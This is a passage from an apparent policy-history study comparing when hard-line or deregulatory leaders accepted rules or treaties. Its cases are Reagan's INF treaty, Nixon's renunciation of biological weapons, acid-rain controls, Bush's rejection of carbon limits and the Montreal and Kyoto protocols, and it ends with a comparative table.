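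Congress did not restore the old threshold. In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements for banks with more than $100 billion, which would have made these banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. Banks campaigned against the plan, some with television advertisements, and the regulators never completed it. One reason may be that the guarantee spared depositors any loss, which left few angry victims to press for tighter rules.

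Since Trump returned to office in 2025, regulators have loosened bank oversight. A lower capital requirement for the largest banks took effect in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of that year. The 2018 threshold was still in force in 2026.

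## Arms control: Reagan, the Soviet Union and the credibility of a hard-liner

American officials who argued against regulating derivatives in 1998 were partly afraid that the business would move to London. In arms control the fear of a rival is much stronger, because a country that keeps to a limit while its rival cheats could lose a war. Reagan's officials could protect American manufacturers by restricting trade with countries outside the ozone treaty, but trade restrictions would not make up for hidden Soviet missiles.

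In December 1987 Reagan signed a treaty abolishing all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also allowed Soviet inspectors to visit American bases and a team of them to live beside a factory in Utah.

### The build-up and the zero option

Reagan made his name nationally in 1976, when he challenged President Gerald Ford for the Republican nomination and attacked détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025), a study of how hard-liners and conciliators make peace, recounts that he called détente a "one-way street" at his first press conference as president. He revived the B-1 bomber, which Jimmy Carter had cancelled, and raised military spending steeply. A secret directive of January 1983 set the goal of fundamentally changing the Soviet Union, according to an article quoted by The Cipher Brief,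 a national security publication. That March he called the country an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down missiles in flight.

The dispute over intermediate-range missiles began before Reagan took office. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 the NATO allies agreed to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and to offer talks in the meantime. In November 1981 he proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped those it already had. Many specialists thought he had chosen terms that Moscow was bound to refuse. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived.

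The 1987 treaty was an unusual reversal because it was very close to the zero option, so Reagan did not have to accept terms he had once rejected. But he had to believe that a Soviet government would keep its word, or that he could catch it if it didn't.

### The autumn of 1983

US-Soviet relations were at their worst in 1983. In June the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two countries were approaching a "red line" of war through miscalculation, according to notes published by the National Security Archive. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

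On 10 October Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war devastates Lawrence, Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November. Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

Reagan's diary only partly supports this claim. He wrote that his reaction to the film was that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. On 18 November he wrote that the film "shows why we must keep on doing what we're doing". Gizmodo concludes from the diary that he thought the film vindicated him. The White House treated the broadcast partly as a public relations problem. Staff answering the telephones that night had a form, now in the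 Reagan Library, for asking callers whether Reagan was on the right track in trying to reduce nuclear weapons.

The film's director, Meyer, makes the strongest claim for its influence. In *Twelve Words That Changed My Life*, he recalls reporters telling him that a survey had found the film changed nobody's mind about whether a nuclear war was winnable, but he believes it changed Reagan's. He writes that Reagan signed the missile treaty in Iceland, but Reagan signed it in Washington, four years after seeing the film.

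Between Reagan's two diary entries, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, as the History News Network describes it, NATO used tactical nuclear weapons after a chemical attack, and the fighting escalated into general nuclear war. At least four features of the exercise were new that year, according to the National Security Archive.

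In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the work of the intelligence agencies, concluded that Soviet commanders may have feared the exercise would hide a real attack. In a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, it judged that "some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or counterattack". The board also criticised an earlier intelligence estimate that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war. The evidence is still thin because few documents on the Soviet preparations are available. The Soviet military was also apparently less worried than the KGB.

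Able Archer itself probably did not change Reagan's mind that autumn. He took no part in the exercise, and the main reports that it had alarmed Moscow did not reach Washington until 1984. But on 18 November he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody should tell them the United States had no such intention.

The same day, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey briefed Reagan on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack, and he called the briefing "a most sobering experience". The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* reports that at about this time he received his first briefing on the war plans and learned that a "winnable" war would kill at least 60 million people. But Thomas Reed, an aide, recalled an earlier exercise, in March 1982, in which Reagan watched red dots marking Soviet warheads cover a map of the United States.

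On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a televised speech about the "common interests" of the United States and the Soviet Union. The political scientist Beth Fischer calls it the turning point in his approach to the Kremlin. A Hoover Institution review of her book lists rival explanations, including that 1984 was an election year. His diary suggests that the change began earlier. In April 1983, six months before he saw the film, he complained that some of his staff opposed any approach to Moscow. He wrote, "I think I'm hard line & will never appease", but added that he wanted to try.

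### Reykjavik and "trust, but verify"

Reagan could make little progress while the Soviet leadership kept changing. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, aged 54, then took over, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Some of Reagan's officials wanted to dismiss the proposal as a publicity stunt. Reagan preferred to accept the goal and ask for details, which would expose the proposal if it was a stunt.

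Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to keep only 100 such warheads each elsewhere. They then discussed cutting long-range weapons by half, and Reagan said he would be willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev agreed, but only if the United States confined SDI research to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles include limits on SDI, and that summer both sides agreed to eliminate those missiles worldwide.

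Reagan liked to repeat a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". When he did so at the signing ceremony, Gorbachev complained that he said it at every meeting. The treaty set out how to verify:

- Each government listed its missiles, launchers and bases, and the other's inspectors checked the list.
- Inspectors watched the destruction of the missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, by mid-1991.
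- For 13 years each side could inspect former missile sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.
- Each side could keep a permanent team outside one of the other's factories. The Americans chose Votkinsk, where the Soviets still made a long-range missile with a first stage like the SS-20's.

A total ban is easier to check than a limit. If each side may keep 100 missiles, an inspector who sees one learns very little, because it may be one of the 100. If the limit is zero, one missile or test flight is proof of cheating.

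Inspection also posed a risk to the country demanding it. American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect any suspicious site. Once Gorbachev accepted inspections in principle, American officials began to worry that Soviet inspectors would see secret weapons work, and the United States narrowed its own proposal.

The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the American government accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty. Russia had changed in several ways by then, so the end of inspections may not explain the violation, but inspectors might have discovered it sooner.

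### What moved Reagan

Historians disagree about the end of the Cold War partly because some are explaining why the Soviet Union gave way and others are explaining why Reagan wanted an agreement. Edwards (2020), in *How Ronald Reagan Won the Cold War*, credits a deliberate plan to win by putting pressure on a weakening Soviet system. Boot (2024), in *Ronald Reagan didn't win the cold war*, argues that this is a myth that now encourages mistaken policies towards China. Passport (2023), a newsletter for historians of American diplomacy, published a roundtable on William Inboden's admiring history of Reagan's foreign policy, in which one reviewer finds that many causes of the Cold War's end had little to do with Washington.

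The build-up probably affected the terms of the missile treaty. Without American missiles in Europe, Moscow would have had little reason to scrap its SS-20s. But the American missiles had been arriving since 1983, and neither Andropov nor Chernenko offered to give up the SS-20s in return. Gorbachev's arrival as leader therefore explains the timing of the treaty better than the build-up does.

Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, gives more weight to Reagan's empathy and willingness to learn than to his suspicions, and stresses his wish to avoid Armageddon. Paul Lettow's 2005 book on Reagan and nuclear weapons traces Reagan's hope of abolishing them to long before his presidency. That view fits both Reykjavik, where Reagan went further than his generals or allies wanted, and SDI, which he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete.

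The most convincing account combines Reagan's old dislike of nuclear weapons with Gorbachev's arrival. Reagan had proposed the zero option two years before he saw the film or heard the briefing of November 1983, so neither can have given him the idea. They may have made talks seem more urgent, but fear can't explain why nothing came of that urgency until a Soviet leader was willing to accept the proposal.

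### Why a hard-liner can sign

Reagan also had to get his treaty past the Senate and his own supporters. Some conservatives were furious, and the activist Howard Phillips called him "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda". The Senate still approved the treaty in May 1988, by 93 votes to 5. The familiar explanation is that only Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have gone to China in 1972.

Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) turned the proverb into a model in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China*. It works in steps:

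1. The best policy depends partly on taste and partly on circumstances, such as whether a rival can be trusted.
2. The leader knows the circumstances. Voters don't, and they are also unsure how far the leader's own preferences have shifted.
3. The leader commits to a policy before an election.
4. Voters try to work out the circumstances from the proposal. A dove's offer of peace may reflect only a taste for peace, but a hawk would be unlikely to make one unless circumstances favoured it.
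5. Voters then choose between the leader and a challenger.

Suppose voters think there is a 30 percent chance that a deal with a rival is safe. A dove would sign every safe deal and 70 percent of unsafe ones, while a hawk would sign 90 percent of safe deals and 5 percent of unsafe ones. The chance that the deal is safe rises to only 38 percent if the dove signs, but to 89 percent if the hawk does. In this invented example, the hawk signs less than a third of the time and the dove nearly four-fifths, which illustrates why reversals by hawks are rare.

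In a 1995 version of the paper, Cukierman and Tommasi found that each party is more likely than its rival to carry out moderate policies from its own side, but its rival is more likely to carry out the extreme ones. They expected these reversals when the change is large and rare, the leader needs majority support, and voters cannot judge the results before they vote. One of their examples is Carlos Menem's market reforms in Argentina, which his Peronist party had traditionally opposed. They admitted that Margaret Thatcher's privatisations were an obvious counterexample, since she had always wanted them.

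Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, add the condition that the dispute must depend on information, so that people would agree if they knew the facts. If it depends on values, a hard-liner's change of position gives voters with different values no reason to change their minds.

Rivals may also prefer to deal with a hard-liner. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred rightists, and in July 1986 Nixon himself urged Gorbachev to negotiate with Reagan instead of waiting for a more conciliatory president. After Reagan's death, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Goldfien argues that this advantage depends on elections. Gorbachev did not need to persuade voters, so he could be openly conciliatory and replace hawkish officials such as his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. On this theory, the leaders most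 likely to make peace are hawks in democracies and doves in dictatorships.

Goldfien tests the theory on two successes, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel, so the study can't show how often such pairs fail. The labels are also uncertain. Goldfien calls Egypt's Anwar Sadat a dove, while Cukierman and Tommasi call him a hawk because he had gone to war with Israel in 1973.

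### Survey experiments and treaty votes

Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea on voters in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. In the experiment they describe in a newspaper article (Mattes and Weeks, 2018), they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017. Everyone read about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced tension with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied whether the president was a hawk or a dove, and a Democrat or a Republican. Half the sample then read that the president had withdrawn troops and cancelled exercises, and the other half read that nothing had changed.

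Compared with doing nothing, withdrawal raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, they punished both presidents, but the dove more. If China responded in a friendly way, approval of the hawk rose, while the dove was still less popular than one who had done nothing. Respondents were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, as the model predicts, and saw the hawk as more moderate.

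A hawk's peaceful gestures may impress foreigners less than they impress voters at home. In two survey experiments in 2021, a total of about 4,600 Americans were asked about an imaginary Russian president who closed bases in the Arctic. When the United States was the stronger power there and Russia closed one base, about 30 percent wanted to close American bases in return if the president was a hawk. That share was 16 points higher if he was a dove. When Russia was stronger and closed one base, few people wanted to reciprocate whether he was a hawk or a dove. A hawk who is credible at home therefore probably needs to offer a rival other evidence of sincerity, such as inspections.

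Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, did not run a survey. They used a formal model and compared four nuclear treaties, and they asked what a dove must pay to get a treaty through the Senate. In their model, a politician's satisfaction is

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

where *m* is the share of national resources spent on the military, *f* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician cares about the balance of power. A hawk has a high *g*.

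Suppose the country spends 6 percent and its rival 4 percent, and a treaty would halve both. If the rival complies, the balance stays the same and everyone in the country gains from the 3 points saved. If the rival cheats, the country's share of their combined military effort falls from 60 percent to 43 percent. The table shows the result for a hawk with a *g* of 0.36 and a dove with a *g* of 0.16, again with invented numbers.

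| Net gain from signing, in points | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | +3.0 | −3.2 |
| Dove | +3.0 | +0.3 |

A dovish president gains even from a treaty that the rival breaks, so senators can't tell from the president's signature whether the deal is safe. They need a hawkish colleague who understands defence to vouch for it, and that colleague can ask for something in return, usually more military spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium.

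Nixon's 1972 agreements limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences passed the Senate 88 to 2. He promised the military a new submarine and bomber, which he wanted anyway. For the next agreement, SALT II, Carter needed the support of Senator Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat. Nunn asked for military spending to rise 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, instead of the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter agreed to about 4 percent in December 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month and he gave up on ratification.

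In 2003 the Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's treaty with Russia to reduce deployed warheads, even though it had no new inspections. In 2010 Barack Obama's New START treaty, which had similar terms and its own inspection system, passed by only 71 to 26, after he had promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal.

These comparisons are suggestive, but Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and the parties were further apart in 2010 than in 2003. Republican senators may have resisted Obama's treaty because he was a Democrat, and in the model partisanship has the same effect as hawkishness. The survey separates the two better because Mattes and Weeks assigned the president's party at random. But it measured immediate reactions to a short story about an invented president, without a real opposition campaign.

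### From missiles to regulation

None of this research tests whether voters or legislators trust a deregulatory leader who supports a new rule. Cukierman and Tommasi's model gives a reason to expect that they would, since someone known for opposing regulation would rarely propose a strict rule without good evidence of danger. Reagan's economists had extra influence in the ozone dispute for much the same reason.

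Two differences make the comparison with regulation uncertain. Kreps and colleagues point out that few interest groups lobby on arms control, and most of those are ideological. On issues that distribute money, such as trade, lobbies give Congress their own information, so the president has less of an information advantage and more people to win over with concessions. Regulation usually resembles trade in this respect. Voters may also suspect that a pro-business leader who backs a rule is helping favoured companies against their competitors, whereas a hawk who makes peace has little else to gain from it.

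A hard-liner's advantage also applies only to winning approval at home. In May 2018 Mattes and Weeks suggested that Trump's reputation as a hawk might help him sell a deal with North Korea to Americans. He met Kim Jong Un the next month and again in February 2019, but the second summit ended without an agreement and North Korea kept its weapons.

### Nixon and biological weapons

Nixon gave up biological weapons without inspections or any Soviet promise in return. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

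Public concern about chemical and biological weapons had grown since March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the weapons. Scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, argued that germs were slow and unpredictable on the battlefield. They were also cheap, so American research might show poorer countries how to threaten the United States. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon reasoning that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons anyway. Because Nixon thought germ weapons were nearly useless, he had little reason to fear a rival who kept them.

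The army finished destroying its stocks in 1973. By then more than a hundred countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

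The Soviet programme does not show that Nixon was wrong to stop, because he had never relied on American biological weapons to deter Soviet ones, and the United States kept its nuclear weapons. But his example did not persuade Moscow to stop too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the United States may have been partly responsible, because American double agents were feeding Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. Soviet leaders who believed those reports would have thought that Nixon was cheating, and they had no inspectors to tell them otherwise.

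## Sceptics who did not change: acid rain and climate

Nixon could easily give up biological weapons because he thought them nearly useless, but nobody in Washington thought that about coal. Reagan refused for eight years to limit the sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations, and George W. Bush refused to limit their carbon dioxide. Each also approved a strict rule on something else while in office, so the refusals may show which conditions for accepting regulation were missing on acid rain and climate.

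### Acid rain under Reagan

Power stations that burn coal give off sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and comes down in rain, snow or dust. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, trace much of the problem to earlier pollution rules. To meet the local air standards of the 1970s, electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, which reduced pollution nearby but let the acid fall up to hundreds of miles downwind.

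Many of the worst plants stood in the Ohio River valley, while the damaged lakes and forests were in the north-east and Canada, so the people who would pay for controls lived in different places from the people who would benefit. According to Sports Illustrated's *Playing Games with Acid Rain* (1987), more than half of Canada's acid rain came from American sources, while only a tenth of America's came from Canada. Canada could therefore complain, but it had little to offer in exchange for American controls.

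Reagan's usual answer to acid rain was more research. Congress had authorised a ten-year study in 1980, before he took office, and his officials argued that a law should wait for better evidence. William Ruckelshaus, whom Reagan brought back to run the EPA in 1983, promised a decision by August of that year. In October he told a conference that a Cabinet council had twice vetoed his proposals, according to *An Acid Reign*, a student opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson. That December the White House aide Fuller circulated a plan to announce negotiations with Canada on cutting the pollution (*Acid Rain Meeting*, 1983). The next budget doubled research spending to $55.5 million but proposed no controls, as the journal BioScience reported in *More of the same on acid rain*.

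Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, kept pressing. In March 1985 he and Reagan each appointed an envoy. Reagan's was Drew Lewis, his former transport secretary, who soon told New England's governors that denying the link between sulphur and acid rain was like denying that smoking causes cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Emissary on Acid Rain Calls for Action*. In January 1986 the envoys proposed spending $5 billion over five years on cleaner ways to burn coal, with industry paying half. Reagan's budget director asked where the money would come from. Reagan had argued in private that acid rain was natural, according to Time's *Acid Rain Calling for a $5 Billion Remedy*. In March 1986 he endorsed the envoys' report in a statement (Reagan Library, 1986) and supported research on clean coal, but he set no limit on emissions. Mulroney left another summit without a limit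 in April 1987, less than three months before Reagan chose the strictest option on CFCs.

Scientific doubt can't explain the difference, because the doubt about ozone was greater. Benedick (2005) reminded a Senate committee that when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, nobody had measured any increase in ultraviolet radiation at ground level, and the available readings showed a decrease. The EPA's leadership can't explain it either, because Lee Thomas, who argued for the automatic CFC cut, had told senators in December 1985 that a decision on acid rain might take three more years.

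Several conditions that helped the ozone treaty were missing for acid rain, though. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, but coal companies had no substitute for high-sulphur coal. A lawsuit had forced the EPA to set a date for deciding on CFCs, whereas the states and environmental groups that sued over acid rain lost, according to the legal guide *Acid Rain Controls*. Reagan's economists never gave him a 100-to-1 ratio of benefits to costs for acid-rain controls, and as late as 1990 some studies projected that the two would be about equal. Any of these differences could explain the refusal, and comparing only two cases can't show which ones mattered.

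### The 1990 amendments

George H. W. Bush campaigned in 1988 as an environmentalist and promised to cut sulphur dioxide. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, stepped down as the Senate's Democratic leader in January 1989, and George Mitchell of Maine, a downwind state, replaced him. The Clean Air Act Amendments passed in 1990 by 89 votes to 11 in the Senate and 401 to 21 in the House, with 87 percent of Republicans in each chamber in favour.

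The law required electricity companies to cut their yearly sulphur dioxide emissions to about half the 1980 level. From 1995 it covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, and from 2000 nearly every power station that burned fossil fuels. The government gave each plant allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and plants could sell the ones they didn't need. Companies owed $2,000 for each ton they emitted beyond their allowances.

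Suppose two plants each emit 200 tons and receive 150 allowances. The first can cut emissions for $200 a ton and the second for $800. If each cuts 50 tons, the total cost is $50,000. If the first cuts 100 tons and sells its 50 spare allowances to the second for $500 each, total emissions are the same and the cuts cost only $20,000. Both companies are better off than without the trade.

This design suited a president who disliked telling companies how to run their plants. It also let Congress favour the regions whose votes it needed by giving them free allowances, and the total limit stayed the same however the allowances were divided. Electricity companies would have fought an auction, though economists could have argued for one. Legislators also added incentives to fit sulphur-removing equipment, partly to protect the mines that produced high-sulphur coal.

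Schmalensee sat on Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, so he is not a neutral judge of the scheme, but the record supports his favourable view. Emissions from power stations fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, while the electricity they generated from coal rose by a quarter. Trading cost between 15 and 90 percent less than more prescriptive rules would have, depending on the comparison. But about a third of the early reduction came from railway deregulation, which had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheap enough to burn in the Midwest.

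Cost-benefit analysis did little to bring the law about. Officials set the target near the point where further cuts would become much more expensive, and made it large enough to honour Bush's pledge. The benefits were later estimated at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 percent of the benefit came from improved human health due to fewer fine sulphate particles, and most of the evidence for that effect appeared after 1990. Reagan's delay therefore did much more harm than his economists could have told him. If Bush had waited for estimated benefits to exceed costs, he would probably not have signed the law either.

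### George W. Bush and carbon dioxide

In September 2000, in a close race against Al Gore, the younger Bush also promised to make power stations reduce four pollutants, including carbon dioxide. His EPA administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, repeated the promise to foreign ministers in early March 2001. Four Republican senators then wrote to ask where he stood. On 13 March, less than eight weeks after taking office, he replied that he would not limit carbon dioxide, which he said was not a pollutant under the Clean Air Act. He cited an Energy Department forecast that limits would push companies from coal to gas and raise electricity prices, at a time when California was short of power.

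Electoral competition led George H. W. Bush to promise action on acid rain in 1988 and George W. Bush to promise limits on carbon dioxide from power stations in 2000, but only the first promise became law. The Senate majority leader supported the elder Bush's promise, while Republican senators wanted the younger Bush to drop his. Carbon dioxide was also harder to cut. A power station could remove sulphur from its smoke or buy low-sulphur coal, but in 2001 the practical way to cut carbon dioxide was to burn less coal.

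Bush's letter also rejected the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. He objected that it exempted "80% of the world", including China and India, and would damage the economy. He also cited a 95–0 Senate vote, but the Senate held it in July 1997, before the protocol existed, on a resolution opposing any treaty that harmed the economy or left out developing countries. The protocol had already stalled when Bush rejected it, because Clinton had signed it but never submitted it to the Senate for approval.

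In June 2001 George W. Bush acknowledged that the National Academy of Sciences attributed recent warming largely to human activity, but he still called the Kyoto Protocol fatally flawed, so his opposition was not simply a denial of the science. Leaders who are convinced that a danger exists may still reject a particular remedy.

Bush was willing to regulate the same power stations for other pollutants. In 2002 he proposed a much lower limit on sulphur dioxide. When Congress did not pass it, the EPA issued a rule in 2005 to cut emissions by 70 percent from their 2003 level. By then the health benefits were well known and companies had a decade's experience of trading emission allowances. A federal court struck the rule down in 2008, then left it in force while the EPA wrote a replacement.

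### Montreal and Kyoto side by side

Sunstein claims that domestic costs and benefits drove American policy. He bases this claim on the monetary figures in the table, which are in 1985 dollars for Montreal and 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who would bear the harm | Every country; skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people | Unevenly spread: 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9 percent of output, the United States 0.45 percent and China 0.2 percent, while Russia would gain |
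| US benefits and costs if all members complied | $3,575 billion; $21 billion | $12 billion; $325 billion |
| US benefits and costs of acting alone | $1,373 billion; $21 billion | About zero; $325 billion |
| Substitutes | Companies expected to sell them within years | None that could quickly replace coal and oil |
| Developing countries | Delayed limits, with money from 1990 | No limits |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade in the chemicals | None |

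Sunstein, following the economist Scott Barrett, argues that the United States would have gained by acting alone on CFCs. Countries often need a treaty because each would prefer to let the others pay, but the United States, the largest producer, had no reason to hold back. Acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. The forecast was that the ozone layer would be 16 percent thinner by 2050 without controls and 10 percent thinner if only the United States acted. By 2100 the losses would be 50 and 49 percent, because other countries' use would have grown. With the treaty, the loss would stay below 2 percent at both dates, so the United States also had good reason to want other countries to act.

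Kyoto failed every part of this test. By one forecast, it would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it did not limit the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. Sunstein adds that several governments were praised for accepting it but gave up little. By 1997 German emissions were already 10 percent below their 1990 level because East German industry had collapsed. Russia's limit was equal to its 1990 emissions, when it was emitting only about 70 percent of that amount.

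The case is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The Montreal figures come from the EPA's full study, which Reagan did not have when he decided, although his economists' estimates pointed the same way. The Kyoto figures were contested at the time. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that the benefits for the world as a whole should exceed the costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible, whereas Sunstein's world totals show a loss.

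In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan (2008), two economists at the Congressional Budget Office, objected that the climate estimates turn a small chance of catastrophe into a modest, certain loss. They suggested treating emission cuts as insurance. Shultz remembered Reagan thinking about ozone this way, so a Republican president could have made the same argument about climate in 2001. Bush did not, perhaps because cutting greenhouse gas emissions would have cost so much more than protecting the ozone layer.

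Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, raises a more basic objection, that no agreed cost-benefit analysis did much to shape American policy on Kyoto. He draws on his own experience as a government official for most of the 1990s and later as head of an environmental law group. He points instead to Bush's dislike of regulation and of binding international law, the administration's ties to the oil industry, and a Senate that rarely approved environmental treaties. His title comes from a White House ceremony in 2001, where one of his staff asked Bush why he would not sign. Three people who were there gave Magraw slightly different versions of Bush's answer, which was that it wouldn't be "cool".

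Magraw admits that the remark could express a judgement about costs or simple distaste. His other reasons are hard to separate from Sunstein's, since an administration close to the oil industry would hear a lot about the cost of limits. But a dislike of treaties and regulation can't be the whole explanation, because Reagan shared much of that dislike and still backed the Montreal Protocol.

Sunstein warns that he has "only two data points". Acid rain adds two more, only one of which fits his account. Reagan refused controls whose benefits seemed roughly equal to their costs, as Sunstein would predict, but George H. W. Bush then accepted them when the estimates were no better. California also fits poorly. In 2006 its Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, signed a law to return the state's greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020, though the state acting alone could not noticeably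 affect the climate. Sunstein suggests that legislators hoped to encourage others to act and to make clean technology cheaper. Domestic costs and benefits probably limit what a president can get through Congress, but they do not determine what the president will attempt.

Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) attributes more of the success on ozone and the failure on climate to the treaties themselves. He accepts that ozone was the easier problem, but thinks it looks easy mainly in hindsight. The Montreal Protocol's limits were permanent, while Kyoto's lasted five years. A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to one.

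Barrett contrasts this with the tariffs Bush put on imported steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the European Union prepared tariffs on goods that included citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed to win in 2004. He lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the European ones took effect. Nobody could put similar pressure on him for ignoring Kyoto.

### Replacing people instead of persuading them

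American policy on ozone began to change in 1983, although Reagan's views had not. Anne Gorsuch, his first EPA administrator, resigned that March after the House of Representatives held her in contempt for withholding documents about toxic waste. Under Ruckelshaus, her successor, the United States began to support a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, a shift that Sunstein links to Gorsuch's departure. A year earlier, American delegates had told other governments that the United States would not have banned aerosols at home if it had known in 1977 what it had learned since. The new position cost American companies almost nothing, because they already faced such a ban at home.

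Ruckelshaus's appointment achieved nothing on acid rain, because he needed the Cabinet's agreement and then a new law. An agency head can change only the policies the president leaves to the agency. Whitman faced the same limit in 2001, when Bush dropped the climate promise she had just defended abroad.

The change of president in 1989 did more to bring about acid-rain controls. Nobody persuaded Reagan to accept them, and the ten-year study he had told Congress to wait for was only just finishing when Congress passed the law. It is unclear whether Bush had changed his mind since running the task force on regulatory relief. He may have wanted the controls for years but been unable to say so as vice president.

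Replacing an official can produce a rule faster than converting one, but the next replacement can undo it. A converted leader may also bring supporters along, as Reagan did with his missile treaty. The elder Bush's conservative approach to acid rain did not keep Republican support for long. In 2009, when the House passed a bill to trade carbon dioxide permits, only 4 percent of Republicans voted for it, and opponents called it "cap-and-tax".

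### The cases compared

Refusals are scarce, so the table includes the derivatives dispute under Clinton, although he was not a deregulatory leader. "Against" means a factor pushed the leader away from the rule.

| Case | Sudden harm | Votes | Cost-benefit case | Company or lobby support | Fear for markets | Hard-liner's credibility | New people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | | | | | | | |
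| Nixon, air pollution, 1970 | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reagan, lead in petrol, 1985 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reagan, CFCs, 1987 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reagan, missiles, 1987 | Partly | No | No | Not relevant | No | Yes | Yes, in Moscow |
| G. H. W. Bush, acid rain, 1990 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| G. W. Bush, company accounts, 2002 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
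| Merkel, nuclear power, 2011 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trump, bump stocks, 2018 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Trump, Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trump, flavoured vaping, 2019 (later weakened) | Yes | Against | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Refused** | | | | | | | |
| Reagan, acid rain, 1981–1989 | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | At the EPA only |
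| Clinton, derivatives, 1998–2000 | Partly | No | No | No | Against | No | No |
| G. W. Bush, carbon dioxide, 2001 | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |

No mechanism appears in every approval. All three refusals had neither a strong cost-benefit case nor support from the regulated companies, but five of the approvals also had neither. Those two factors may help a rule win approval, but the table gives no reason to think a leader needs them.

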